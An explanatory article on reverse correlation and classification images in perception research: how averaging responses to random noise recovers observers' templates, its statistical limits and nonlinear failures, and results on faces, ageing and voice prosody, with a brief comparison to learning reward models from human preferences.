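# Reverse correlation and the inference of human concepts and values from reactions to generated stimuli

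## What is reverse correlation, and why use it to study concepts?

Reverse correlation is a method for estimating what a person looks or listens for when making a judgement. A researcher presents many items that vary at random, records a simple response to each one, and works out which random variations went with which responses. The result is often a picture, such as a blurry letter or a face that looks more trustworthy than the one the researcher started with. Neuroscientists used an early form of the method to study nerve cells. Psychologists later used it to study concepts, here meaning only whatever a person relies on when deciding that a face looks male or that a syllable is "ba".

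### The letter S experiment

*Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003) reports a minimal example of reverse correlation. Participants viewed images of white noise, 50 pixels on a side, in which each pixel's value was random and independent of its neighbours. They said whether each image contained the letter S. None did, but the participants firmly believed they were seeing the letter, and when Gosselin and Schyns averaged the noise according to the responses, an S appeared. Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, note that an S emerged from each participant's responses alone. Each participant had to judge 20,000 images.

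Among thousands of random images, some will by chance match the shape of an S slightly better than others. If a person says "yes" a little more often to those images, an S-like pattern becomes visible in the average of the "yes" images, because noise unrelated to the response cancels out. If the person pressed the keys at random, the average would fade towards an even grey.

The effect extends beyond letters. Smith, Gosselin and Schyns (2012), in *Measuring internal representations from behavioral and brain data*, obtained rough outlines of faces from individual people who had looked only at noise. In *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation* (Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian, 2004), two people looked for a large plus sign in relief in random-dot stereograms (pairs of dot patterns that give an impression of depth), none of which contained one.

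Because the display contains no signal, any shape in the average has to come from the person responding. But the experimenters told people to look for an S, so each person's average showed how that person expected an S to look in that square.

This experiment illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The person who responds is the *observer*, even when the task is to listen. Each item shown for judgement is a *stimulus*, and one presentation together with its response is a *trial*. The random variation the experimenter adds to the stimuli is *external noise*. The experimenter must record this noise pixel by pixel, because the analysis consists of sorting the noise from each trial by response.

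The remaining terms come from a simple model of how the observer decides. Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, describe it as a longstanding model of decision making and apply it to listeners telling "aba" from "ada". The observer has a *template*, a set of weights with one for each feature of the stimulus. In the S experiment, the template has 2,500 weights, one per pixel. The observer multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the products to get a single number, the *decision variable*. If that number exceeds a fixed *criterion*, the observer says "yes". The lower the criterion, the more readily the observer says "yes".

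The same person may respond differently to the same stimulus on different trials, so the model also adds a random quantity, called *internal noise*, to the decision variable on every trial. The experimenter can neither set nor record this noise.

The model assumes only that observers respond roughly as if they did this arithmetic, not that they do it knowingly. The *classification image* is the researcher's estimate of the template, made by averaging the noise patterns according to the responses they drew. If the model holds and the noise is suitable, the estimate approaches the template, up to a scale factor, as trials accumulate. The template is a supposed property of the observer, whereas the classification image is a picture with sampling error, though much of the literature conflates them in passing.

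### Where the method came from

Physiologists using reverse correlation presented white noise to an animal, recorded the impulses of a nerve cell, and averaged the stretches of noise just before each impulse. This average approximates the pattern the cell responds to. Roop and colleagues trace the standard method to work by De Boer and Kuyper, and say that psychologists later adapted it by replacing the nerve impulse with a key press.

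Ahumada and Lovell took that step in 1971, with sound. They had observers listen for a 500-Hz tone in noise and used the responses to estimate how much weight the observers gave to each frequency. In the 1990s Ahumada applied the approach to vision, in a study of how people judge whether two line segments are aligned. Varnet and colleagues find it odd that a technique invented to study hearing was then used mostly by vision researchers for decades.

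These early experiments grew out of signal detection, in which every stimulus contains noise and some also contain a real signal. The experimenter counts how often the observer detects the signal and how often they report one that is absent, which is a false alarm. Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch (2017) explain in *Visualising mental representations* that false alarms are the informative errors because the noise on those trials happened to resemble what the observer expected. Gosselin and Schyns used stimuli that contained no signal, so every reported signal was a false alarm.

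Pure noise is an inefficient way to study anything more complicated than a letter. In *Making the ineffable explicit*, Mangini and Biederman (2004) had observers classify faces in heavy visual noise, for instance as male or female. The fixed picture under the noise is called the *base image*, and in later work it has often been an average of many photographed faces. Because the base image already shows a face, the noise only has to change it slightly, for example by darkening a brow or making the mouth seem to turn up. Social psychologists adopted this version, and most of the rest of this section describes how they use it.

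The name has two explanations. For the physiologists, the calculation ran backwards in time, from an impulse to the noise that preceded it. Psychologists usually mean that the method reverses an ordinary experiment, in which the experimenter fixes the categories and measures responses to them. To study what makes a face look trustworthy, for example, a researcher would ordinarily choose a feature such as the curve of the mouth, vary it across faces, and test whether ratings change. In reverse correlation, the experimenter varies the stimuli at random, lets the observer decide which ones belong to the category, and infers the category from those decisions.

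The reversal is only partial, because the experimenter still chooses the word that names the category and what can vary in the stimuli. For example, an observer who sees only greyscale noise cannot reveal a preference about hair colour.

### The standard procedure

To make the stimuli for a study of faces, the researcher takes a base image, usually blurs it a little so that it blends with the noise, and generates several hundred random patterns to lay over it. The simplest choice is white noise, which looks something like television static, but most studies in social psychology build each pattern from sine-wave gratings, which are smooth alternating bands of light and dark. The gratings come at five scales from coarse to fine, in six orientations and two phases, and 4,092 random numbers set their contrasts. Together they produce soft blotches and edges of the sizes that matter in faces, but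 the classification image can contain only what such gratings can represent.

Next comes the task, and two forms are common.

- In a *yes/no task* the observer sees one stimulus per trial and says whether it fits the category. The S experiment was of this kind. To get the classification image, the researcher averages the noise from the "yes" trials and subtracts the average from the "no" trials.
- In a *two-image forced choice* the observer sees two stimuli side by side and must pick the one that fits better. Often one carries a noise pattern and the other its exact negative, so that wherever the first is lighter than the base image the second is darker. The researcher averages the patterns of the chosen images.

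In *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception*, Dotsch and Todorov used the two-image task. Participants repeatedly saw two noisy versions of the same face and chose the one that looked more trustworthy or, in other conditions, more untrustworthy, dominant or submissive.

Some researchers show one image at a time and collect ratings on a four-point scale, for example from "probably male" to "probably female", and then usually keep only the trials with a "probably" response. These ratings record how certain the observer was, but the method fails when the base image is far from the category. Dotsch and colleagues had this problem in 2008, when they used a Scandinavian base face to study Dutch participants' images of Moroccan and Chinese faces. Hardly any random variation of that face would look "probably Chinese", and with no such responses there is nothing to average. Making participants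 choose between two images avoids this problem, because one nearly always looks slightly more like the category than the other. According to Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch, nobody had formally compared the two-image and rating tasks as of 2017.

Observers typically complete between 300 and 1,000 trials. The researcher then computes the average noise pattern and lays it over the base image. The averaged values are very small, sometimes orders of magnitude smaller than the range of brightness in the base face, so the researcher has to scale them up to make them visible. If the researcher scales each observer's pattern separately, someone who responded almost at random ends up with an image about as vivid as everyone else's. Using one scaling factor for all observers preserves the difference, and the near-random observers' images stay close to the base face. To make a group image, the researcher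 averages the individual patterns, which makes sense only if the people in the group share roughly the same template.

The last step is to interpret the image. Researchers usually ask new participants to rate it without telling them how it was made. They can also compare it pixel by pixel with another classification image, for instance to see how much a "male" image resembles a "trustworthy" one. But the calculation always produces an image, even from an observer who pressed keys at random, and neither approach fully addresses this problem. *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a score called *infoVal*, which compares the overall strength of the average noise pattern with the strengths that simulated random responders produce on the same stimuli. Researchers interpret it like a z-score, so a value above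 1.96 makes random responding an unlikely explanation.

### Why researchers wanted it

People recognise many things they cannot describe. They can tell at a glance whether a face is male or female, happy or unhappy, but they struggle to explain how, and Mangini and Biederman observed that scientists had not done much better at putting the information into words. One difficulty is that the relevant features may have no names. Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch ask whether a feature is a mouth, a single lip, or the corner of the lip. A researcher who tests features one at a time has unlimited candidates, and finding one that works does not rule out a stronger one elsewhere on the face.

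Questionnaires have a related weakness, because they contain only what the researcher thought to ask. They may also suggest ideas to respondents. Asking Dutch people whether they associate Moroccans with crime, for example, brings up the association even if they weren't thinking of it. In the two-image task that Dotsch and colleagues used, the only instruction was to choose the more Moroccan-looking face, so if the resulting image looks criminal to independent raters, that association came from the observers. Such tasks can also reveal features nobody was looking for. Dotsch and Todorov's dominant face stood out sharply from its background, while the submissive one nearly blended into it. A rating scale for facial dominance would be unlikely to include an item about the contrast of the outline.

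Reverse correlation allows a much larger range of possible answers than a list of questions could cover, and observers need not be able to explain their judgements. *Visualising mental representations* describes the method as free of prior hypotheses, which is true of the individual features but overstates the case, because the choice of base image and noise limits what can appear. For example, a base face with a closed mouth makes it hard to recover any judgement that depends on an open one. Researchers also choose what to ask the independent raters, so they won't learn whether an image looks competent unless they ask about competence.

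### Learning from human feedback on AI outputs

Developers of AI systems also collect large numbers of small judgements about generated items. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a person called a *labeller* sees two outputs, for instance two replies that a chatbot has written to the same request, and picks the better one. Developers gather many such choices and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes an output and gives it a score for how much people would prefer it. The score is an estimate of *utility*, the number that stands for how well an option meets the criterion the labeller is judging by. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their utilities:

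P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

Two outputs of equal utility are each chosen half the time. An output is chosen about 73% of the time if its utility is one unit higher than the other's, and about 88% of the time if it is two units higher.

The developers then have the chatbot produce replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Labellers don't need to read these new replies, because the reward model scores them instead, and it can score far more text than any group of people could read. The reward model's mistakes therefore matter, because the chatbot can learn from them. If labellers tended to pick the longer reply for no good reason, the reward model can learn to give longer replies higher scores, and the chatbot can learn to be long-winded.

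A labeller's choice between two replies looks much like an observer's choice between two noisy faces. In both cases, someone else uses the choices to infer a hidden quantity that would explain them. The question is how much we can learn about people from their reactions to generated items. Success was easy to recognise in the S experiment because everyone already knows what an S looks like, but there is no such picture to compare with an estimate of what people value.

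## How does averaging noise recover a template?

In the letter S experiment, Gosselin and Schyns got a single "yes" or "no" from each trial, but the template they wanted to recover has 2,500 weights. Averaging the noise can recover the template because of a property of random noise, combined with a strong assumption about how people respond. We can use the same mathematics to predict how noisy the recovered image will be, and to identify cases in which the method finds nothing even though the observer knows exactly what to look for.

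### The linear observer

The template model fits in one line. Let T be the template and n the noise on one trial, positive where it lightens the base image and negative where it darkens it. With T·n for the weighted sum, the observer responds "yes" when

T·n + z > c

Here z is the internal noise on that trial and c is the criterion. The base image does not appear because it adds the same amount to the decision variable on every trial, which only shifts c. Roop and colleagues use this equation to simulate observers and cite older experiments to support adding the internal noise just before the response.

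In this model, the evidence from different parts of the face adds up, so a darker brow shifts the decision by the same amount whatever the mouth looks like, and enough light in one place can always make up for darkness in another. People probably don't judge real faces exactly this way, but the model can still be a good approximation if the noise changes the face only slightly.

### Why the average points along the template

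Suppose the experimenter uses Gaussian white noise, drawing each pixel's noise independently from the same bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. We can picture each noise pattern as an arrow in a space with one dimension per pixel. The arrow is equally likely to point in any direction.

We can split any such arrow into a part along T, which is a multiple of the template, and a part at right angles to T, which contributes nothing to T·n. Because the cloud is round and Gaussian, the two parts are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

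Now sort the trials by response. The part at right angles had no influence on the response, so it is as random in the "yes" pile as in the "no" pile, and it averages to zero in both. The part along T did influence the response, and it is larger on average in the "yes" pile. Subtracting one average from the other therefore leaves

mean "yes" noise − mean "no" noise = k × T

where k is a positive number. This is the whole justification for the classification image.

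The length of the difference image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, depends on internal noise. Let ρ² be the share of the variance in the decision variable that comes from external noise, so ρ² is 1 with no internal noise and 0.5 when the two contribute equally. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, and the lower half averages the same distance below. If the internal noise is also Gaussian and the observer is unbiased, saying "yes" on half the trials, the average decision variable therefore differs between the two piles by about 1.6 of its own standard deviations. The noise along T has a correlation of ρ with the decision variable, so its average differs by about 1.6ρσ (the exact constant is 2√(2/π)), which is the length of the difference image.

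Internal noise thus shrinks every pixel of the image by the same factor, leaving the relative weights unchanged. At ρ² = 0.5, the image is about 71% as long as it would be for a perfectly consistent observer. For a given ρ², the image does not depend on the overall size of T. If an unbiased observer has no internal noise, multiplying every weight by ten changes none of the responses, so no analysis of those responses could reveal it.

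### An example with three pixels

The argument is exact for Gaussian noise but hard to check by hand. Suppose instead that a stimulus has three pixels, each light (+1) or dark (−1), and that all eight patterns appear equally often. The observer's template is T = (2, 1, 0), so the first pixel counts twice as much as the second and the third doesn't count. The criterion is zero.

| Noise pattern | T·n | Response without internal noise | Chance of "yes" with logistic internal noise |
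|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 3 | yes | 0.953 |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 3 | yes | 0.953 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 1 | yes | 0.731 |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 1 | yes | 0.731 |
| (−1, +1, +1) | −1 | no | 0.269 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | −1 | no | 0.269 |
| (−1, −1, +1) | −3 | no | 0.047 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −3 | no | 0.047 |

Without internal noise, the observer says "yes" to exactly the four patterns in which the first pixel is light. The second pixel is light in two of those and dark in the other two, so it averages to zero. The average "yes" pattern is (1, 0, 0), the average "no" pattern is (−1, 0, 0), and the difference image is (2, 0, 0). The second weight is missing from the difference image because the first pixel's weight is large enough to determine every response.

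No analysis of these data can distinguish an observer who mildly likes a light second pixel from one who strongly dislikes it, because templates of (200, 1, 0) and (2, −1.9, 0) produce the same eight responses.

The last column adds internal noise drawn from a logistic distribution, which is close to a bell curve. The chance of a "yes" is then 1 / (1 + e^−(T·n)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. We find the average "yes" pattern by weighting each pattern by its chance of a "yes". This gives (0.953 + 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.047) / 2, or about 0.68, for the first pixel and (0.953 − 0.731 + 0.269 − 0.047) / 2, or about 0.22, for the second. The average "no" pattern is the negative of this, so the difference image is about (1.37, 0.44, 0).

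The second pixel reappears in the image because the observer now sometimes says "no" to a pattern whose first pixel is light, and does so more often when the second pixel is dark. It is still too weak, since the ratio of the first pixel's weight to the second's is about three to one in the image but two to one in the template. The derivation above does not cover this case because it requires a round cloud of stimuli, and the eight patterns sit at the corners of a cube. The discrepancy mostly disappears when a stimulus has thousands of pixels of roughly comparable weight, because their sum is then close to Gaussian.

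More internal noise also reduces the distortion. With four times as much, the difference image would be about (0.48, 0.23, 0), which is smaller but has nearly the right ratio. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek explain why in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, which uses simulated nerve cells. Heavy internal noise smooths a sharp threshold into nearly a straight line, and when the chance of a response rises linearly with T·n, averaging can recover the right template for stimulus noise of any distribution.

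Logistic regression avoids the problem. It finds the weights that make the recorded responses most probable, given the logistic curve. Here the logarithm of the odds of a "yes" is T·n. If the second pixel is light, changing the first from dark to light raises the log-odds by 4, from −1 to 3. The pixel's value changes by 2, so its weight is 4/2 = 2. The same calculation gives 1 for the second pixel and 0 for the third, so the regression recovers (2, 1, 0) exactly, given enough trials to estimate the probabilities well. In *Classification images*, a review of the field, Murray (2011) counts the move to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, among the method's main developments.

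The regression has also recovered the overall size of the template, in units of internal noise, but only because the observer is inconsistent. If the observer always followed the first pixel, the responses would show only that it matters more than the second. The occasions when the second pixel tips the balance show how much more. This is relevant to reward models, which apply the same logistic rule to labellers' choices.

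Gaussian noise can also reveal the relative weights, even if the observer is perfectly consistent. Such an observer with this template would produce a difference image of about (1.43, 0.71, 0), which has the correct ratio, because the first pixel's value is sometimes so close to zero that the second pixel determines the choice. Finely graded stimuli can therefore reveal the relative weights, but not the overall strength of the preference.

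### How accurate is the image after N trials?

So far the averages have been exact, as if the number of trials were unlimited. With N trials split evenly between the two responses, each pixel's average within a pile has an error variance of about σ² / (N/2). The difference between the piles then has an error variance of 4σ²/N in each pixel, which comes to 4σ²m/N over all m pixels. The true part of the image has a squared length of (8/π)σ²ρ², from the formula above. Dividing the true part by the error gives

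q = (2/π) × (N/m) × ρ²

and the squared correlation between the classification image and the template is approximately q / (1 + q). The approximation assumes many pixels and a template whose light and dark parts roughly balance.

With m = 2,500, as in the S experiment, the formula gives these squared correlations:

| Trials | No internal noise (ρ² = 1) | Internal noise equal to external noise (ρ² = 0.5) |
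|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

With one trial per pixel and a realistically inconsistent observer, about three-quarters of the variation in the image is sampling error. Even after 20,000 trials, more than a quarter is still sampling error. Gosselin and Schyns therefore needed their 20,000 trials, and a few hundred trials from one observer cannot produce a detailed picture at this resolution.

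Accuracy depends on N and ρ² only through their product, so halving ρ² reduces accuracy as much as discarding half the trials. The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the number of pixels. Sharpee and colleagues find the same proportions for the nerve cells they study, where the expected error grows with the number of stimulus dimensions and falls with the number of recorded impulses.

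An observer with a biased criterion also needs more trials. By the same calculation, one who says "yes" only 16% of the time needs about 45% more trials than an unbiased observer, because the average of the few "yes" trials is noisy. The formula also assumes that the researcher knows nothing in advance about the template. A researcher who assumes that only a few features affect the responses can use sparse estimation to reduce the number of trials needed.

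### Correlated noise

Many experiments use smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together. The average then spreads weight onto pixels that the observer ignores.

Suppose the noise values of two pixels have a correlation of 0.5, and an observer attends only to the first pixel, so that T = (1, 0). On "yes" trials the first pixel is lighter than average, and the second is too because it tends to follow the first. The difference image is therefore proportional to (1, 0.5), and someone looking at it would wrongly conclude that the second pixel matters half as much as the first.

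In general, with Gaussian noise, the difference image is proportional to C × T, where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The remedy is to multiply by the inverse of that matrix:

estimated template ∝ C⁻¹ × (mean "yes" noise − mean "no" noise)

In the two-pixel case, this turns (1, 0.5) back into (1, 0). Roop and colleagues present the same operation as an ordinary regression of the responses on the stimuli. When the pixels are uncorrelated, the regression reduces to subtracting one average from the other.

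Correcting for correlations between pixels amplifies error. If two pixels had a correlation of 0.99, they would rarely differ by much, so the data would contain little information about which one the observer was using. The correction would multiply any estimated difference between them by 100, even though most of that difference might be chance. When the noise is made of sine-wave gratings, as in many face studies, researchers can avoid much of this problem by analysing the gratings' contrasts directly, because the contrasts are random and independent.

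The correction also depends on the noise being Gaussian. Sharpee and colleagues tested it on a simulated nerve cell that nearly always responded when the match between a stimulus and a single template passed a threshold. Multiplying by the inverse covariance recovered the template when the stimuli were Gaussian noise with the same correlations as photographs. When the stimuli were patches of photographs, the corrected image had a correlation of only about 0.14 with the template. The simulation used exact averages, equivalent to unlimited data, so sampling error did not cause the mismatch. Photographs contain edges and large even areas, which a covariance matrix cannot fully describe because it captures only how pixels vary in pairs.

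The alternative is to search for the direction in stimulus space that carries the most information about the response. This method reached 0.92 on the same problem with about 50,000 impulses. The result is encouraging for work with natural stimuli, though human observers rarely give that many responses.

### Forced choice and stimuli with a real signal

In a two-image forced choice, the observer sees noise patterns n_A and n_B and, in the linear model, picks A when

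T·(n_A − n_B) + z > 0

This is the yes/no model with the difference between the two patterns in place of a single pattern, so everything derived above still applies. An observer with no preference for the left or right image has a criterion of zero, which avoids the inefficiency of a lopsided criterion. *Classification image analysis* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2002) gives the estimation procedure and statistical tests for this design. It concentrates on linear observers because their classification images can be read directly as estimates of the weights.

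Pairing a pattern with its exact negative also makes the two images differ more. A pattern and its negative differ by twice as much as either differs from the plain base image, while two unrelated patterns differ by about 1.4 times as much. If external and internal noise contribute equally to the judgement of each image, ρ² is 0.5 for unrelated pairs and about 0.67 for mirrored pairs, provided the internal noise stays the same.

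Many experiments in vision research include a real target, which the analysis has to separate from the noise. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes a forced-choice version with 2,000 trials in each of 24 conditions, where one image in every trial contained the target. The analysis subtracts the noise in the image without the target from the noise in the image with it, then filters the result by the inverse covariance. It gives the result a positive weight if the reader answered correctly and a negative weight if not, because helpful noise makes a correct answer more likely.

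*Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) recommends that, for yes/no tasks with a target, the difference between "yes" and "no" averages be computed separately for each kind of stimulus and the results combined. Sorting by response alone would mix trials on which the observer had very different chances of saying "yes". *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* uses a version of this method with the inverse-covariance correction and notes that the estimate is unbiased only under the "strong" assumption of a linear template.

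### When the observer is not linear

With Gaussian noise, the average points along T even if the response is not linear in T·n. The chance of a "yes" can rise with T·n along almost any curve, including a sudden jump at a threshold. But the average can be misleading when the response depends on more than one template, or when very low values of T·n produce the same response as very high ones.

One way to check the linear model is to test whether the image predicts how well the observer performs. Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, proved that this is possible for a linear observer with internal noise. Absolute efficiency compares an observer with an ideal one that makes the best use of the stimulus. For a known target in white noise, a linear observer's efficiency equals ρ² multiplied by the squared correlation between the observer's template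 and the target. The researcher can estimate both quantities from the classification image, because its length depends on ρ and its direction depends on the template. The researcher must use the image before rescaling it for display, and must allow for sampling error. If people perform about as well as their images predict, the linear model is probably adequate for that task. If they do better, they are using something that the image leaves out.

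An observer can have a definite concept and still produce a blank classification image. For example, if each stimulus has two pixels, each light (+1) or dark (−1), an observer looking for an edge, regardless of which side is lighter, says "yes" to (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and "no" to (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). The "yes" patterns average to (0, 0) and so do the "no" patterns, so the classification image is blank even though the observer made no mistakes. infoVal would score this image no differently from one produced by random responses. Showing the same stimuli twice would reveal the difference, because this observer would give the same answers both times.

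The averages fail here because a pattern and its negative draw the same response. Sharpee and colleagues simulated a nerve cell of this kind, modelled on cells in the visual cortex. It responded when the stimulus strongly matched either of two striped templates, or either template with light and dark reversed, and its average was also zero.

The information is still in the data. In the two-pixel example, multiplying the pixels together gives −1 on every "yes" trial and +1 on every "no" trial. The ordinary method looks only at changes in the mean of the noise, while second-order methods look for such products or for changes in how widely the noise varies. They need far more data or some way to restrict the search, because 2,500 pixels have more than three million products. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* uses a less demanding method for striped targets. It averages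 the power spectrum of the noise, which records how much contrast the noise has at each stripe width and orientation but ignores where the light and dark stripes fall. An observer who doesn't care about the position of the stripes can therefore still produce a clear image, but the researcher has to suspect beforehand that position doesn't matter.

Uncertainty about where a target will appear has a similar effect. An observer looking for a small S that could be anywhere in a large square of noise might say "yes" to an S-like patch at the top left on one trial and at the bottom right on another. The average then contains faint, overlapping copies of the letter at every position. If the template is a light letter with a dark surround and the two balance, the light parts of some copies cancel the dark parts of others and almost nothing remains. The original S experiment probably worked as well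 as it did because its observers expected the letter in roughly the same place and at the same size throughout.

A real target can help by reducing the number of possibilities the observer weighs on that trial. Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, used this to test whether people represent a category with one template or several. A white square appeared under heavy noise at one of four positions, two above the centre of the display and two below, and observers said only whether it was above or below.

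An observer could do this with a single template for "above" that has two light squares side by side, or with separate templates for top left and top right. Gold and colleagues simulated both strategies and sorted the noise into eight groups, one for each combination of the square's true position and the response. With a single template, noise at the two upper positions had equal influence wherever the square was. With separate templates, noise had about 2.5 times as much influence at the square's own position as at the one beside it. When the square is at the top left, the stimulus already resembles the top-left template, so a little noise there changes the decision considerably, while the top-right template has little effect on it.

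Four people completed 4,000 trials each, and their ratio was also about 2.5. The two models usually predict the same response, but their predictions differed strongly on 135 of the human trials. On 113 of those, people responded as the multiple-template model predicted. Sorting the trials by response alone would have merged the separate templates into one image with two light squares, which none of the observers was looking for.

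The evidence from a second task is less clear. Three people each completed 15,000 trials, classifying striped patterns by stripe width while the orientation varied. Their images again depended on which orientation was present, which a single template could not explain. But the multiple-template model predicted individual responses only slightly better than the single-template model, and it predicted that a wider range of stripe widths and orientations would influence responses than the human images showed. Gold and colleagues conclude that an adequate model needs more than one template per category, but they do not claim that theirs is the right one. Both tasks used categories with only two members, and the experimenters knew exactly what each looked like. A category such as "trustworthy face" may have many forms that nobody has listed, and if a study shows only noise over one base face,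 researchers have no true positions or orientations to sort the trials by.

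## What has the method recovered from people?

Researchers have used reverse correlation to study judgements ranging from whether a face is present to whether a voice sounds trustworthy. Each experiment measures how features of the stimuli affected people's choices. Published papers often draw further conclusions about what people expect of others or feel about them, but the classification image alone can't support these conclusions.

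### Faces, from pure noise to particular people

Smith, Gosselin and Schyns ran a version of the letter S experiment with faces. According to *The Hidden Face Within*, Neuroskeptic's account in *Discover* magazine, five people each judged more than 10,000 grids of random black and white squares, taking about a second over each one. The experimenters had told them that half the grids contained a hidden face, although none did. The observers reported a face in 44% of the grids, and all of them were shocked to learn the truth afterwards.

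The 44% is probably due more to the instruction than to anything in the noise. The evidence for a template comes from the difference between each person's average "face" grid and average "no face" grid. For two observers, this difference was a fairly clear face with eyes, a nose and a mouth. For two others it was fainter, and for the fifth it showed no recognisable face. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp differed between "face" and "no face" responses in everyone except the fifth observer.

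*Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) reports grids of 32 by 43 squares, so each template had 1,376 weights. By the accuracy formula derived earlier, 10,000 trials should give a squared correlation of about 0.7 between image and template, even if internal noise equals external noise. The missing face is therefore unlikely to be due to too few trials. The fifth observer may have answered almost at random, or may have looked for faces in different places on different trials. The scalp recordings fit near-random answering better, but recordings from one person are weak evidence.

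The finding that people expect faces to have eyes and a mouth is unsurprising, but it shows that the method can work for one person at a time on something more complicated than a letter. The method cannot recover more realistic faces from white noise because, as Schyns and colleagues point out, natural features consist of dense clusters of related pixels, which independent random pixels almost never form.

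Mangini and Biederman avoided this problem by using a base face midway between two categories. Observers classified it under heavy noise as male or female, as happy or unhappy, or as Tom Cruise or John Travolta, without knowing that the underlying face stayed the same throughout a task. Mangini and Biederman then subtracted the average noise for one answer from the average for the other. When they combined the result with the base face, the images looked to them like excellent prototypes of each category.

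These images show a contrast between two answers. A feature that Cruise and Travolta share cannot appear in the difference between "Cruise" noise and "Travolta" noise, even if people rely on it heavily to recognise either man. The experiment therefore recovered what observers used to tell the two actors apart, not a full memory of Tom Cruise's face. *Visualising mental representations* adds that noise-based studies have had little success recovering the faces of particular people unless the base image already resembles them.

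Schyns and colleagues describe a more successful approach, which replaces pixel noise with random variation in a statistical model of three-dimensional faces. On each trial, participants saw six invented faces that shared the age, sex and ethnicity of someone they knew, such as "Mary". They picked the face most like her and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. The researchers could check the results against a model of Mary's actual face. One typical participant's image correctly showed a thinner nose and a more pouting mouth than average. Schyns and colleagues acknowledge that participants can reveal only what the face model can represent.

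### Age as younger and older people picture it

Results about age can also be checked, because other people can say how old a face looks. *With Age Comes Representational Wisdom in Social Signals* (van Rijsbergen, Jaworska and colleagues, 2014) compared how six people aged 18 to 25 and six aged 56 to 75 picture ageing. The base face was an average of 84 photographs of men and women. On each trial, observers saw three noisy versions of it and chose the one that best fitted a target age range (20–35, 40–55 or 60–80). Each person completed 1,080 trials per range, and the researchers added up the noise from the chosen faces separately for each range.

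They then laid the resulting images over 12 new base faces and asked 22 other people to type in an age for each. They subtracted the age each person gave the base face on its own from that person's estimate. The estimates for the older observers' images rose steadily across the three age ranges. The younger observers' images made the middle-aged and old faces look about equally old, and people overestimated the age of the middle-aged ones by 11 years.

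Every observer's image of old age had a dark crease running from the nose to the corner of the mouth, and most also had a darkened centre of the face. Only the older observers' images had jowls. Someone writing a questionnaire about ageing would probably have thought of wrinkles and jowls, but perhaps not of a darker centre of the face, and would have had little reason to expect jowls only in older people's images.

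Van Rijsbergen and colleagues conclude that younger people divide faces into "young" and "old", while older people represent age more accurately. The measurements support only the narrower claim that six younger people produced poor images of middle age. Younger raters told the finished faces apart as well as older raters did, so younger people can see the difference. The paper does not explain this mismatch.

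Middle age is also harder for the method to capture than old age. An observer looking for an old face can favor whichever faces look older, but one looking for a middle-aged face should reject faces that are too old as well as faces that are too young. If the base face already looks close to middle-aged, the two kinds of rejection partly cancel in the average. This can't be the whole explanation, because the older observers succeeded with the same base face, but it is a reason to trust the images of old age more than those of middle age.

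### Trustworthiness and dominance in voices and faces

Speech is a convenient test case because a few numbers can describe the pitch of a short word. *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation* (Ponsot, Burred and colleagues, 2018) reports a preliminary experiment with the French word "vraiment" ("really"), which can be a question or a statement depending on its melody. The researchers flattened the pitch of a recording and then shifted it at random at seven points, typically by a little less than a semitone. Five listeners each heard 700 pairs of these versions and chose the one in each pair that sounded more like a question. The average pitch contour of the chosen versions, minus that of the rejected ones, rose markedly at the end of the word.

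Reverse correlation measures only what listeners expect a question to sound like, which can differ from how speakers usually ask one. Listeners expected a rising tone, but *CLEESE*, a paper about the software that alters the voices, cites an analysis of 216 real questions in which yes/no questions most often had a falling tone.

Ponsot and colleagues used the word "bonjour" in their main experiment. Twenty-one listeners chose the more dominant-sounding version in each pair, and another 23 chose the more trustworthy-sounding one. Every listener did about 700 trials with each of two voices, a man's and a woman's, on different days. The dominant "bonjour" fell gradually in pitch over both syllables, while the trustworthy one rose quickly on the second. Male and female listeners produced much the same contours. Each listener's contours for the two voices were also very similar, as we would expect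 with over 100 trials for each of the six points on the contour.

Linguists had long associated falling pitch with dominance. The method added the exact shape of the pitch contour, in steps of less than a tenth of a second, which listeners could not plausibly have described in a questionnaire.

Ponsot and colleagues next applied the contours to new recordings and had 40 new people rate them, 21 for dominance and 19 for trustworthiness. The dominant contour made other speakers' "bonjour" sound more dominant, and to a lesser extent did the same for other two-syllable words. Turning the trustworthy contour upside down made "bonjour" sound less trustworthy, but the original contour did not significantly raise trust, and neither version had the expected effect on other words. The dominance result thus looks like a fairly general rule about how French listeners hear short words, but the trustworthiness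 result may apply to little more than "bonjour".

Part of the trouble may be that trust does not keep rising with pitch. In the second experiment, large increases in average pitch made voices seem less trustworthy. A linear template cannot represent this reversal, because increasing a feature with a positive weight always raises the decision variable.

Dotsch and Todorov studied the same two traits and their opposites in faces, using the two-image choice described earlier. Independent raters agreed that the images showed the intended traits. The trustworthy face had a slight smile and somewhat feminine features, while the untrustworthy one looked a little angry and more masculine. The dominant face was strongly masculine. In tests on clusters of pixels, most of the relevant information was around the mouth, eyes, eyebrows and hair.

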